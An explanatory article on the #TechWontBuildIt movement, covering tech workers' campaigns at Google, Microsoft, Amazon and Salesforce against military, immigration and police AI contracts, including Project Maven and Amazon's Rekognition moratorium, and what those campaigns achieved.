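# TechWontBuildIt: tech workers refusing military and surveillance AI work

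## What was #TechWontBuildIt, and who was behind it?

#TechWontBuildIt was a slogan and hashtag that technology workers in the United States took up in the summer of 2018. Under it, employees of large technology companies asked their employers to drop contracts with the military, the immigration authorities and the police, and a few of them refused to do the work themselves. No organisation had that name. The group that did most to spread the slogan was the Tech Workers Coalition (TWC), a volunteer labour group of engineers and service workers. The campaigns themselves ran separately inside Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and some smaller firms.

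### The week of 17 June 2018

The hashtag came out of public anger at the Trump administration's "zero tolerance" policy, under which US border officials took children from their parents. On Sunday 17 June, a Twitter user drew attention to a January blog post in which Microsoft said it was proud that its cloud services supported the work of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports people. *The case for building worker power at Microsoft* (Liu, 2018) collects the posts that followed. In one of them, on the Monday, the TWC urged Microsoft staff to decide not to be complicit and then to talk to a coworker they trusted. Anyone unsure how to start that conversation could message the group.

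On Tuesday Microsoft employees sent their chief executive, Satya Nadella, an open letter asking him to cancel a $19.4 million contract with ICE. Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* included the full text. Trump reversed the separation policy on Wednesday, but the protest continued. On Thursday more than 100 Amazon employees, by Business Insider's count, signed a letter asking Jeff Bezos to stop selling face recognition to police and to stop hosting Palantir, a data-analysis company that supplies ICE.

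The Tech Workers Coalition's *Issue 5* (2018), a newsletter of Friday 22 June, reported that on Thursday Amazon workers "told Jeff Bezos that #TechWontBuildIt". The workers' letter, which Gizmodo Australia printed in full, does not contain the hashtag, so the label was the TWC's addition. The nearest line in the letter is "We refuse to build the platform that powers ICE". The hashtag was already the title of an open forum, which the same newsletter advertised for 2 July. Nobody seems to have recorded who first wrote the phrase, and neither the newsletter nor the press reports on the forums credit anyone.

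The first forum took place at the public library in Redmond, the Seattle suburb where Microsoft has its headquarters. By 29 June, when the Tech Workers Coalition published *Issue 6*, the group had added a second forum at the Women's Building in San Francisco, on the evening of the same day as the first. More than 100 people came to the San Francisco forum, the city's public radio station KQED reported in *In a Direct Challenge to Their Employers, Tech Workers Begin to Organize*. Many would speak to reporters only anonymously. One said his company had threatened to fire him if he talked to the media again, and that he had since hired a lawyer.

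A second report from the same evening, KQED's *The Latest Tech 'Disruption'*, describes a person at the back of the room who argued that if the workers there did not build a harmful tool, no one would. The crowd murmured agreement. The claim is easy to attack because another company can usually take over a contract that the first one drops. Liu had answered that objection two weeks earlier, arguing that it counts against refusal at a single firm and is therefore a reason to organise across the whole industry. On her argument, the work may still move to competing firms until their workers refuse as well. Her answer also fits the wording of the slogan, which refers to "tech" rather than to any one company.

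By 27 July, the Tech Workers Coalition was writing in its *Issue 10* of a "#techwontbuildit movement" larger than its members had imagined. Journalists and organisers came to use the hashtag as a collective name for the campaigns at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, and later for similar protests.

### IBM and the Never Again pledge

Speakers at the San Francisco forum repeatedly drew comparisons with IBM, whose punch-card machines helped the Nazi government classify and murder Jews. The Amazon letter made the same comparison. Liu explained that it appealed to people who write software because IBM's founder, Thomas Watson, decided to keep the German business and there is no record of any significant objection from employees. Organisers concluded that engineers share responsibility for what their tools do. However, nobody at IBM is known to have refused the work, so the history doesn't show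 whether refusal would have worked. Liu acknowledged that the two situations "may not be identical".

The name of an earlier protest, the Never Again pledge, also referred to IBM. *How Technology Workers Are Organizing to Resist Trump* (Yachot, 2017) traces the pledge to a meeting of technology workers at the San Francisco offices of the payments company Stripe in late November 2016, after Trump's election. Trump had promised a database to monitor Muslims. Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at the software company Slack, drafted the pledge with several co-organisers and advice from civil society groups. Its signers refused "to build a database of people based on their Constitutionally-protected religious beliefs" or to help with mass deportations. They also promised to press their companies to collect less data that would make ethnic or religious targeting easier, and to destroy high-risk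 datasets responsibly (P2P Foundation, *Never Again Campaign*).

The Never Again pledge went online on 13 December 2016, the day before the heads of several large technology companies met Trump at Trump Tower. It launched with about 60 names. When the organisers closed it eight days later, it had 2,843, according to Magzter's *Tech Workers Revolt*. Volunteers had checked the signatures by hand. The pledge's *About the pledge organizers* page says the organisers chose a specific, public pledge because people are more likely to keep a promise they make in public, and a specific promise is harder to evade than a statement of principle.

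Yachot, writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), judged the activism effective because within days Apple, Google and Uber all said they would not help build a Muslim registry. That was easy to promise while the registry was still only campaign talk. The pledge was also weak in practice. Ben Tarnoff, in *The Making of the Tech Worker Movement*, points out that it offered signers a range of responses, from destroying data to whistleblowing to resigning, but did not settle how they would stop a company from going ahead. An organiser of the later Google campaign told him, "You're not going to get a project titled 'Muslim database.'" Harmful work was more likely to arrive as an ordinary cloud or image-recognition contract, and a single engineer who objected could do little about it.

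### The Tech Workers Coalition

The TWC argued that technology workers should act together at work, as other employees do. Rachel Melendes, who had worked in a technology company's cafeteria and became an organiser for the service workers' union Unite Here, started the group in 2014 with Matt Schaefer, a software engineer. *The Beginnings of TWC (excerpt from Against Tech Oligarchy)* (Tan and Redwine, 2026) names the two as founders. In 2018 members avoided the word "founder", which KQED attributed to its associations with Silicon Valley's business culture. At the time, the group had no central organiser and ran on volunteers, local chapters and a shared Slack workspace. It was close to several unions but was not one itself, as the Tech Workers Coalition's home page, *Worker power in the tech industry*, shows.

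Most of TWC's early work had nothing to do with military or police contracts. In November 2016 it began helping a union organise security guards on Silicon Valley campuses. In 2017 it joined the campaign of cafeteria workers at Facebook, who officially worked for a contractor, Flagship Facility Services. TWC members who were Facebook engineers handed out bilingual flyers, asked about workers' rights at company meetings and got union organisers into the main campus on guest passes. They also sat in a nearby Starbucks to help cafeteria staff sign union cards after their shifts. About 500 workers won their union that July. A TWC volunteer told New Socialist that an engineer's badge was useful in this kind of campaign because its holder could walk around a campus and survey workers where a union official could not.

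The group also campaigned over tech companies' government contracts. In January 2017 about 70 people, including employees of Facebook, Google and Intel, joined its protest outside Palantir's headquarters. In April 2018 it launched a petition, *Tech should not be in the business of war*, addressed to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM. The petition asked Google to break its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to identify objects in drone footage. It asked the other three companies to stay out of such work and called on technology workers to adopt binding ethical standards for AI.

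The petition drew 332 signatures. The TWC marked it a success on 1 June, the day news broke that Google would not renew the contract, and claimed the result as a victory for employees across the industry. So small a petition can't have added much to the letter that over 3,000 people inside Google had already signed. But the petition's signers had promised never to "just follow orders", and the TWC repeated that promise in the 22 June newsletter that spread the hashtag.

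It is hard to measure how much the TWC shaped the campaigns inside the companies, partly because its own members have written much of the history. Tan and Redwine are both long-standing members, and Tarnoff discloses that he has been involved since 2016. Tan and Redwine write that Microsoft was so large and compartmentalised that Tan, who was organising there, first met other discontented colleagues on the TWC's Slack and brought them into the committee that already existed inside the company. From outside the group, The Christian Science Monitor's *Silicon Valley employees increasingly push companies on ethics* describes the TWC teaching employees skills such as building consensus between teams. These accounts suggest that the TWC trained workers and introduced them to each other, but left decisions to the people in each company.

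### Why engineers called themselves workers

Melendes and Schaefer chose the term "tech worker" deliberately. In the mid-2010s, most people in the industry would have found it odd to call a software engineer with a high salary and company stock a "worker". The founders meant the term to cover cafeteria staff, content moderators and programmers, and to suggest that all of them had interests opposed to management's.

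Tarnoff sets out the reasoning most fully. Engineers are paid well and have some freedom in how they work, and a few will become rich, but they have no say over what the company invests in or which products it makes. The Trump Tower meeting made this clear to many who had assumed that their employers shared their values. He uses the sociologist Erik Olin Wright's term "contradictory" to describe their class position, which is part owner and part worker. If engineers lack control for the same reason as the janitors, they can try to gain it in the same way, through collective action.

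Software engineers also have an advantage over janitors because they are expensive to hire and train, and can usually find another job. Managers therefore fear low morale in itself, and Tarnoff thinks engineers can threaten profits just by making their discontent known, without stopping work. This explains why anyone expected a letter to have an effect. The engineers' power therefore also depends on the labour market, and The Nation's *Move Fast and Build Solidarity* warned in 2019 that their confidence could fade once jobs became scarce.

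The same article also calls the definition of a tech worker broad "almost to the point of being meaningless", and its reporting gives this criticism some support. In October 2018 a security guard tackled an Uber driver who was trying to deliver a petition at the company's headquarters, while Google staff who held a much larger walkout a few weeks later met no such force. Worker power also does not necessarily lead workers to refuse military work, since unionised workers at Boeing and Lockheed Martin build weapons. Tarnoff accepts part of this criticism, noting that many of the engineers who protested preferred to talk about professional ethics and corporate responsibility rather than class.

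In Tarnoff's account, a small circle around the TWC learned to see themselves as workers from cafeteria workers and guards, and this prepared them to protest over contracts. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found a different order across the industry. Using a new dataset of workplace activism, they showed that protest over pay and conditions was more likely at a company six months to a year after protest over social issues. They argue that professionals object to a project because they want their work to do some good, and that the resulting conflict with management teaches them to see themselves as labour. The time lag cannot rule out that some companies had more restless staff to begin with. Still, the finding suggests that most people who signed a letter in June 2018 did not need to think of themselves as workers first.

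### How a campaign could put pressure on a company

Asking an employer to drop a particular customer was in any case unusual. Jennifer Chatman, a business professor at Berkeley, called it almost unheard of in WNYC's *Tech Workers Demand CEOs Stop Doing Business With ICE, Other U.S. Agencies*. Employees who wanted to do it had several means available:

- An open letter is a signed demand to management. It costs the company no labour, and it works through publicity and through managers' fear of losing staff and recruits.
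- Work refusal means declining an assigned task. It delays the product, and the delay is longer when few other people can do the task.
- Resignation makes the company find and train a replacement, though the person who leaves gives up any influence inside.
- Withdrawal of code is open to programmers who publish software for anyone to use. If they delete it or change its licence, companies that rely on it have to find a substitute.
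- An alliance with outside groups or shareholders brings in people whom the company cannot fire, and who can affect its reputation, its sales or its share price.

Amazon faced outside pressure before its own employees wrote. The ACLU's *Letter from Shareholders to Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos regarding Rekognition* (2018), dated 18 June, opposed the sale of face recognition to governments. It was delivered with over 150,000 petition signatures and a letter from nearly 70 organisations, which also opposed such sales. In July the civil rights group Color of Change joined Microsoft workers in delivering over 300,000 signatures against the ICE contract.

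Employees mostly wrote letters, and few withheld any labour. The Microsoft and Amazon letters both use the word "refuse", but neither names a task that the signers would stop doing or a date by which management had to answer. The TWC wrote in July that corporations respond only to money, but a letter affects a company's finances only indirectly. KQED noted that few people took part relative to the size of the companies.

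Abdalla (2025), in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*, counted 153 actions by Google and Microsoft workers that US newspapers reported between the late 1980s and March 2025. Anonymous leaks made up 22%, petitions and other passive protest inside the company another 22%, and lawsuits 16%. The count covers all kinds of grievances, including pay and harassment, and probably misses quiet refusals, since newspapers rarely report on an engineer who persuades a manager to give them a different assignment.

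Some people did withdraw their labour in June 2018. Mat Marquis, a developer, cancelled his contract with Microsoft over the company's work with ICE, and the artist Jer Thorp pulled out of a talk at a company event. Marquis told Gizmodo that he had never worked with the team behind Azure, the cloud service ICE was buying, so his departure did not remove anyone from the contract he was protesting.

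## How did Google's workers end its Project Maven contract, and what did that change?

On 1 June 2018, Google told its cloud staff that it would not renew its contract for Project Maven, the Pentagon's drone-footage programme. This was a concession to employees after a campaign of about nine months. For the first five months, most people at Google did not know that the contract existed. Employees at Microsoft and Amazon wrote to their own chief executives later that June.

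### From internal complaints to an open letter

Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. The Intercept described this as an attempt to conceal the contract. Much of the detail about the early opposition comes from an organiser whom Tarnoff interviewed under the pseudonym Kim. By Kim's account, some staff objected as soon as Google signed, and by January 2018 at least a dozen teams had heard of the project. Employees from several of those teams took their concerns to Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, and to the human resources and ethics compliance teams, which dismissed the concerns.

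The objectors then described the project on Google's internal social network. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer, also drew attention to it in an internal blog post, according to an excerpt from *The Great Google Revolt* on the AI Now Institute's website. By late February the news had spread throughout the company. Greene insisted that Maven had no offensive purpose, and many employees challenged her directly in the comments.

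Encouraged by the response, the group helped write an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It asked him to cancel the contract and adopt a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology" (quoted in Eaves, 2018, *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). About 100 people signed it on the first night and 1,000 within a day.

That same day, Greene defended Maven at a company-wide meeting. An employee who had left the Defense Department to avoid this kind of work asked what voice she had besides the question session. Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, answered that being able to ask the question was her voice. Kim thought the remark helped the campaign enormously, and says another 500 or 600 people signed that day. Kim is partisan, but *Inside Google's Civil War* (Kowitt, 2019), which draws on interviews with 32 current and former employees,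 gives much the same account of the exchange.

From then on, small groups worked more or less independently. One made sure somebody asked about Maven at every company-wide meeting. Another kept a list of people who had resigned over it, and a third produced mocking memes, which management began to use as a measure of discontent. A few employees stopped interviewing job candidates, which they called "interview strikes". Management responded with three two-hour meetings, one each for the American, European and Asian offices, at which anyone could speak. Kim says executives hoped some staff would defend the project, but hardly anyone did.

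In April the letter leaked to the *New York Times*, and outside groups joined the protest, including the Tech Workers Coalition with its petition. Gizmodo (2018) reported that about a dozen employees were resigning by mid-May, in the first known mass resignation at Google over a business decision. "The strongest possible statement I could take against this was to leave," one of them said. Some objected to any military work, and others thought humans should do the potentially lethal job of analyzing drone footage. Several also complained that executives had stopped listening.

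Published signature counts for the protest vary, probably mostly because more people signed over time. The *Bulletin* reported more than 3,000 in April, academics writing in support of the campaign cited over 3,100 in May, and Gizmodo reported nearly 4,000 in the middle of that month. Kowitt and Tarnoff both give a final total of nearly 5,000. The number of resignations is less certain. The Intercept also put it at nearly a dozen, while Tarnoff and Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, wrote of "dozens". The lower figure looks safer for May, because Gizmodo had spoken to several of the people leaving and to sources who had seen an internal document with their reasons, but others left later.

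Greene announced the decision on 1 June at a regular Friday briefing for cloud staff. Google would keep working on Maven until the contract expired in March 2019. The news surprised Kim, who said some campaigners had been getting discouraged. Kim still wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately.

### The Group of Nine

Well before the announcement, some engineers in the cloud division had gone further than signing a letter. They declined to work on an "air gap", according to Bloomberg's *Google engineers refused to build security tool to win military contracts* (2018). Ordinary cloud services keep many customers' data on the same servers, while an air gap gives one customer physically separate machines, which government agencies handling classified information usually want. Colleagues who admired the engineers called them the Group of Nine.

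Urs Hölzle, Google's top technical executive, heard their objections and said the company would postpone the feature, according to one of Bloomberg's sources. Another source said the group got the feature's scope reduced. Bloomberg relied on four current and former employees, none of whom would name the engineers.

Unlike employees who only signed, the nine withheld labour that Google needed for a much bigger contract. Amazon and Microsoft already had the "High" security certificates needed to host sensitive government data. Google had only the "Moderate" one, which covered almost 80% of government cloud contracts. Without measures such as the air gap, Google would struggle to win parts of JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Bids were due in October, so even a postponement could hurt. Bloomberg's sources also thought the refusal had set off the larger protests.

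This leverage had limits. Bloomberg noted that the air gap was not technically very difficult and that Google could easily find other engineers to build it. But Laura Nolan, a senior engineer at Google in Dublin, recalled in an interview with the Internet Health Report (2022) that a colleague told her in late 2017 that her team would have to help build air-gapped data centres for Maven, and she replied that this would be complex and expensive. If she was right, replacing the nine would have taken Google time, and it would have had to find the replacements while thousands of its workers were signing a letter against the project.

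### Why Google's management gave way

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) gives the most systematic explanation from the period. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, defines bargaining power as the ability to impose losses on the other side if there is no agreement, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. By this measure AI specialists were in a strong position, because companies could not easily replace them and even those with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Google also sold to the public, which made it sensitive to bad publicity. Belfield saw weaknesses too, since few technology workers belonged to a union and non-disclosure agreements kept many from speaking out even after they left.

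Belfield also treated the employees as a "veto player", a party whose consent is necessary for any change. The Pentagon and the companies' managers seemed to think that only they had to agree on military AI, and they were unprepared when the staff refused. He suggested that the ethics principles then under discussion at the Pentagon might bring the parties closer together, but this doesn't show that the protest produced those principles.

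Scarce AI talent does not explain everything about Maven. The nine were cloud engineers, and Kowitt found that site reliability engineers, who keep Google's services running, led much of the organising at the company. But Pichai's account fits Belfield's theory quite well. "We don't run the company by referendum," he said later that year, explaining that he had listened to the people who actually worked on building AI. A chief executive has reasons to play down a revolt, but if he was telling the truth, a small number of researchers may have influenced the decision more than several thousand signatures did.

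Google's internal culture made the protest much easier to organise. The company had encouraged employees to criticise its decisions since its founding, and gave them mailing lists, a social network and regular chances to question executives. Its staff were also international. In May, a *New York Times* opinion piece argued that Google should keep the contract for American national security. According to Kim, the argument had little appeal inside the company, even among people who did not want to cancel the contract.

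Management then lost much of its remaining credibility over money. Greene had told staff that Maven was worth $9 million, but Bloomberg reported that Google expected $15 million at first and eventually as much as $250 million a year. In April the news site Defense One revealed that the project was part of Google's effort to win JEDI, after executives had presented it as a one-off. On 8 June Greene admitted in an internal email that the $9 million figure was wrong. She wrote that she had not corrected it earlier because the correction would have leaked and started another round of press coverage.

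Executives had also said that Google was supplying only open-source software, which the Pentagon could have used without Google's help. The academics who wrote in support of the employees disputed this because Google was also providing engineering expertise. Kim and Laura Nolan both describe plans for a custom interface that would let analysts track people, vehicles and buildings over time.

In May, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of researchers who want to restrict autonomous weapons, published its *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*. Maven still relied on human analysts, but the letter warned that commanders would be tempted to reduce human review as they came to trust the software, and that the military already planned to put image analysis on the drones themselves. It added that more accurate image recognition would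 not fix strikes that target people for their pattern of behaviour, because the legal basis for such strikes was in doubt. The letter asked Google to end the contract, keep its users' personal data out of military operations and support a ban on autonomous weapons.

The letter had 1,179 signatures by 25 June. Kim thought it had a "massive effect" because its signatories were hard to dismiss. They included Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, and Terry Winograd, who had supervised Google co-founder Larry Page at Stanford.

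### What Google conceded, and for how long

On 7 June 2018 Google published its AI Principles, in which it pledged not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" (quoted in City AM, *Google chief executive Sundar Pichai sets out AI principles*, 2018). More broadly, it excluded technologies likely to cause overall harm and those whose purpose violated international law or human rights.

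The weapons rule was much narrower than the ban on all "warfare technology" that employees had asked for. Greene (2018), in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud*, wrote that Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, healthcare, productivity tools and other cloud services. She also refused to cancel Maven early, saying that Google honours its contracts. It isn't clear that the rule would have excluded Maven, since management had always described the project as a way to flag images for human analysts.

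Laura Nolan finally left because of the principles. She told the Internet Health Report that a weapon is only "the tip of the spear", with a great deal of surveillance and analysis behind it, and that Google was interested in that supporting work. She also thought the rule on surveillance was nearly meaningless because no treaty sets international norms for it. Governments with powerful intelligence agencies do as they like, and she read the rule as allowing Google to work for any of them.

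In October 2018, four days before bids were due, Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI (Detrick 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*). Google said that it could not be sure the contract would fit its AI Principles, and that parts of the work required government certifications it did not have (Silicon Republic, *No return to JEDI as Google walks away*). It added that it would have bid for some portions if the Pentagon had been willing to divide the contract among several suppliers, which suggests that the principles were not an absolute bar. Employees can fairly claim some credit for Google's concern about the principles, which came out of their campaign. They may also have contributed to the lack of certifications, because the air gap was one of the measures that Google lacked.

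Google's concession on Maven was less complete than it first appeared. In a 2019 email to staff that The Intercept obtained, Kent Walker, a senior vice president, said another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service, though not on Google's AI products. He added that Google's internal ethics review had approved the new supplier.

Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance lasted six years and eight months. Google removed it in February 2025 when it revised its AI principles (Beatrice Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026). The principles had never been part of a contract with the employees, so management could change them without asking anyone. In 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models for any lawful purpose.

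### Dragonfly

In August 2018, two months after the Maven announcement, The Intercept revealed that Google was developing a censored search engine for China. The project, code-named Dragonfly, would have blocked information on subjects such as democracy and human rights. Executives had learned to be careful about what employees could find out. They often discussed Dragonfly only in person and took no notes at important meetings, according to The Intercept (2018), which spoke to four people with inside knowledge of the project. Some people who contributed to Dragonfly did not know what their work was for, so they had no chance to refuse it.

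Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned. He told Kowitt that he was the sixth or seventh employee to give Dragonfly as a reason for leaving, and that he had been "literally profiting from a company suppressing political speech". He then wrote to a US Senate committee that was about to question Google's chief privacy officer. Other employees published an open letter. By the end of the year Google had told everyone on the project that it was moving them to other work, and it later said it had no plans to launch search in China.

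The Dragonfly campaign had a more complete result than the Maven one, because the Pentagon could take Maven to another company, while only Google could launch its own search engine. Still, the campaigners were not very hopeful about repeating it. In an email that Belfield quotes, two employees who circulated the Dragonfly letter called fighting one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

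### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Kim heard this objection often during the Maven campaign, and later events largely support it. The Pentagon used Google's algorithms in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, Kraus's (2026) review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that another company then maintained the algorithms until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Kraus writes that Microsoft and Amazon "were happy to take" Google's place.

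Palantir gained more than any other company. It did a somewhat different job from Google, though it is often described as Google's replacement. Google supplied software that recognised objects in video. In 2018 the project's head, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, began working with Palantir and others on a platform to show the video, the detections and other data on one screen. Palantir's version became the Maven Smart System. Before then, Palantir's business with the Pentagon had seemed to be winding down, and one member of the Maven team told Manson that the project "brought Palantir back to life".

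The US Army started testing the Maven Smart System for targeting in 2020. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, an American unit used it to pass possible targets to Ukrainian forces, as many as 267 in one day. NATO bought its own version in 2025, and The Wire China reports that all US military commands now have the system. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to techyes' *Project maven military ai katrina manson* (2026), the system was the most important of the AI tools that made that pace possible.

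So the refusal did not keep AI out of targeting, though it may have delayed its use there. The best evidence for a delay comes from a member of the Maven team who resented the refusal. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians. Maven had no part in the strike, and he blamed Google's resistance, claiming that the ten would have lived if nobody had delayed the technology. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and it is impossible to check what better software would have shown that day. But if he was right about the delay, no other company immediately took over Google's work.

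His assumption that earlier AI would have saved lives is also doubtful. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where US forces introduced it in December 2017. It also describes a strike in Syria during the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, months after Google's contract had ended. Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, a farm labourer named Barakat, lost an arm. He said they had been on their way home from work, a claim the US military rejected.

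Laura Nolan answered the objection by telling the Internet Health Report that no individual can stop a large corporation, but anyone can decline to contribute and then speak about it in public. Her answer does not depend on what happens to the project. Kim made the more ambitious argument that when workers at one company refuse to build something, workers elsewhere find it easier to do the same. Events in 2018 fit that prediction, as the letters at Microsoft and Amazon followed within three weeks of Google's announcement. Nolan also later founded a group called TechWontBuildIt Dublin, according to *Laura Nolan*, her profile on the website of the arms-control committee ICRAC.

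Other companies, including Palantir, still took on Maven. Belfield pointed out that Palantir depends on a few large clients and so has less to fear from public opinion than Google, whose users can go elsewhere. The same kind of protest would therefore have had less force at Palantir.

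## Why did campaigns against immigration, police and Army contracts win less?

Google was still fairly new to military work when its employees pushed it out of Project Maven. Microsoft had worked with the Defense Department for four decades, its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *Technology and the US military* (2018). It had more business to protect, and its executives were willing to defend that business in public. Employee support also looked much weaker at Microsoft. Nearly 5,000 Google employees, roughly 6% of its staff, signed the Maven letter. More than 300 of Microsoft's roughly 131,000 employees had signed the letter against ICE when a group of scholars endorsed it that summer.

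### Three letters at Microsoft

The $19.4 million contract gave ICE a government version of Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. At first, over 100 employees asked Nadella to cancel it, according to Mother Jones' *Tech Employees Are Rallying Against Their Companies’ Work With ICE*. Nadella called the separation of families "abhorrent" but told staff that Microsoft's work for ICE had nothing to do with it. He said the company was supporting email, calendar and document systems, according to Maldonado's (2019) summary in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*.

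Garcia Montes's *An Open Letter to Microsoft*, the scholars' petition, quoted a January blog post in which Microsoft said Azure would help ICE "accelerate facial recognition and identification". Nadella's email did not mention facial recognition. The signers objected to any work for ICE, but the email answered a narrower complaint, and Microsoft kept the contract.

The dispute reached GitHub, a code-hosting company owned by Microsoft, in October 2019. GitHub's chief executive told staff that it would renew a contract with ICE worth about $200,000 and give $500,000 to charities that helped immigrants. Employees wrote back asking for cancellation, but GitHub, too, kept its contract. Fortune (2019) reported that the employees stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation.

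The letter against JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract, appeared in October 2018, days after Google withdrew. It asked Microsoft not to bid and quoted a Pentagon official saying the programme was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". Like Liu, the writers wanted workers at any company that took the contract to refuse as well, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*.

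The Microsoft employees who opposed the $10 billion Pentagon contract published anonymously on the blogging site Medium. *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*, in The Hill, reported Medium's confirmation that they worked at Microsoft. Gizmodo Australia noted that they did not say how many they were, so management could not tell how many people they spoke for. They also objected too late, after Microsoft had, in Smith's words, "readily decided this summer" to compete. Microsoft won the contract in 2019, and the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon. The successor contract went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

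In February 2019 a group calling itself Microsoft Workers 4 Good objected to a $479 million contract to adapt HoloLens, the company's augmented-reality headset, for the Army. The headset would overlay targeting information and night vision on a soldier's view. Microsoft had sold software to the military before, but the group, quoted by GeekWire, argued that the company had now "crossed the line into weapons development". Engineers had built HoloLens for other purposes, and some of them learned only afterwards what the Army wanted it for.

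The group demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract, stop all weapons work under a public policy, and appoint an independent ethics board with the power to enforce that policy (Auganix, *Microsoft employees call on company to end $479 million IVAS contract*, 2019). Organisers told CNN (2019) that more than 100 employees had signed, and the count later passed 250, according to Task & Purpose's *‘We do not want to become war profiteers’*. Nadella rejected the demands within days.

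The headset failed anyway, for reasons unrelated to the protest. The Army's plans had grown to a ten-year contract that Defence Industry Europe valued at up to $22 billion. Soldiers found the headsets heavy and poor in low light, and an Army evaluation concluded that they worked no better than existing equipment. Seck (2026) reports in *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* that the programme ended after nearly $2 billion of spending. Almost 10,000 headsets are going into storage, though the GAO, Congress's spending watchdog, says the Army may use some for testing. The Army still wants the kind of headset that the signers refused to build, and the defence company Anduril, which took over from Microsoft in 2025, is developing a successor under a $159 million contract.

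### Salesforce's ethics office

In March 2018 Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and staff, signed a contract with US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). CBP used the software for recruitment and for what Salesforce employees, in a letter dated 25 June, called managing "border activities". Broke-Ass Stuart's *Salesforce Employees Join #TechWontBuildIt Fight* prints the letter and cites a count of 650 signers, about 2% of the workforce and a much higher share than at Microsoft.

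In a polite letter, Salesforce employees appealed to the company's "core value of Equality" and asked the chief executive, Marc Benioff, to re-examine the contract and speak out against CBP's practices. The press reported this as a demand to cancel the contract, but the employees did not quite go that far. Benioff kept the contract, and a spokesperson said the company knew of no Salesforce service that CBP was using to separate families.

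Salesforce instead offered $1 million to organisations helping separated families. RAICES, a Texas charity that gives immigrants legal help, turned down its $250,000 share because Salesforce would not end its contract with CBP.

The signers did get a response to another request in their letter, for a plan to examine how customers used all of Salesforce's products. The company later set up an Office of Ethical and Humane Use of Technology, and a spokesperson told Maldonado that conversations with employees had led to it. In 2019 Salesforce also barred retailers from using some of its software to sell military-style rifles. So it was willing to restrict private customers on ethical grounds, but it did not similarly restrict the border agency at the center of the dispute.

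### Amazon's police moratorium

In their June 2018 letter, Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling Rekognition, its image-analysis service, to police and to stop hosting Palantir. The ACLU had been campaigning against the police sales since May. When Gray (2018) asked for a response for *Amazon Employees Want Jeff Bezos to Stop Selling Rekognition to Law Enforcement*, Amazon pointed to a blog post it had already written in response to the ACLU. In the post, it argued that it was wrong to ban a promising technology because bad actors might misuse it. The company changed nothing, though more than 400 employees had objected by January 2019, according to a coalition letter that Human Rights Watch (2019) published.

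Outside pressure on Amazon kept growing. In July 2018 the ACLU ran photographs of members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. Amazon replied that the test had used too low a confidence setting. In January 2019 the researchers Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported that Rekognition misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women 31% of the time and made no such errors for lighter-skinned men. Amazon objected that guessing someone's sex is a different task from matching a face.

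Dozens of AI researchers, including Yoshua Bengio, defended the study in an open letter that spring and asked Amazon to stop selling the service to police. In May, a shareholder proposal to restrict sales to governments won about 2% of the vote, and Amazon did not stop the police sales.

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020. IBM announced on 8 June that it was leaving the face-recognition business, as Security Sales & Integration's *Amazon Halts Police Use of Facial Recognition Software for a Year* reported. Two days later, Amazon suspended police use of its face-recognition software for a year. The timing strongly suggests that the protests over Floyd's murder, and probably IBM's example, were decisive, though the earlier campaigns had already given Amazon an obvious concession to make.

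In its 2022 proxy statement to shareholders, Amazon credits discussions with customers, researchers, academics, policymakers and civil society groups, but does not list employees. A company might prefer not to admit that its staff had influenced it. But the same letter also asked Amazon to stop hosting Palantir, and Amazon did not, which again suggests that the workers had little direct influence. Their main contribution was probably indirect, because civil-rights groups could tell Amazon that its own senior engineers agreed with them.

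In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium "until further notice", Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reported. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future objected that Amazon could "flip the switch" whenever it liked (Common Dreams (2021) carried her comments). It has not done so. The May 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, still contain the moratorium, but it is narrow:

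- It covers face comparison, which estimates whether two images show the same person. Rekognition's other features remain available to police.
- It applies to "police departments" and to criminal investigations. Police may still use face comparison to find missing people.
- The same terms set conditions for "law enforcement agencies" that use face comparison in criminal investigations, such as training and public disclosure. Those conditions would have little purpose if the moratorium covered every such agency.

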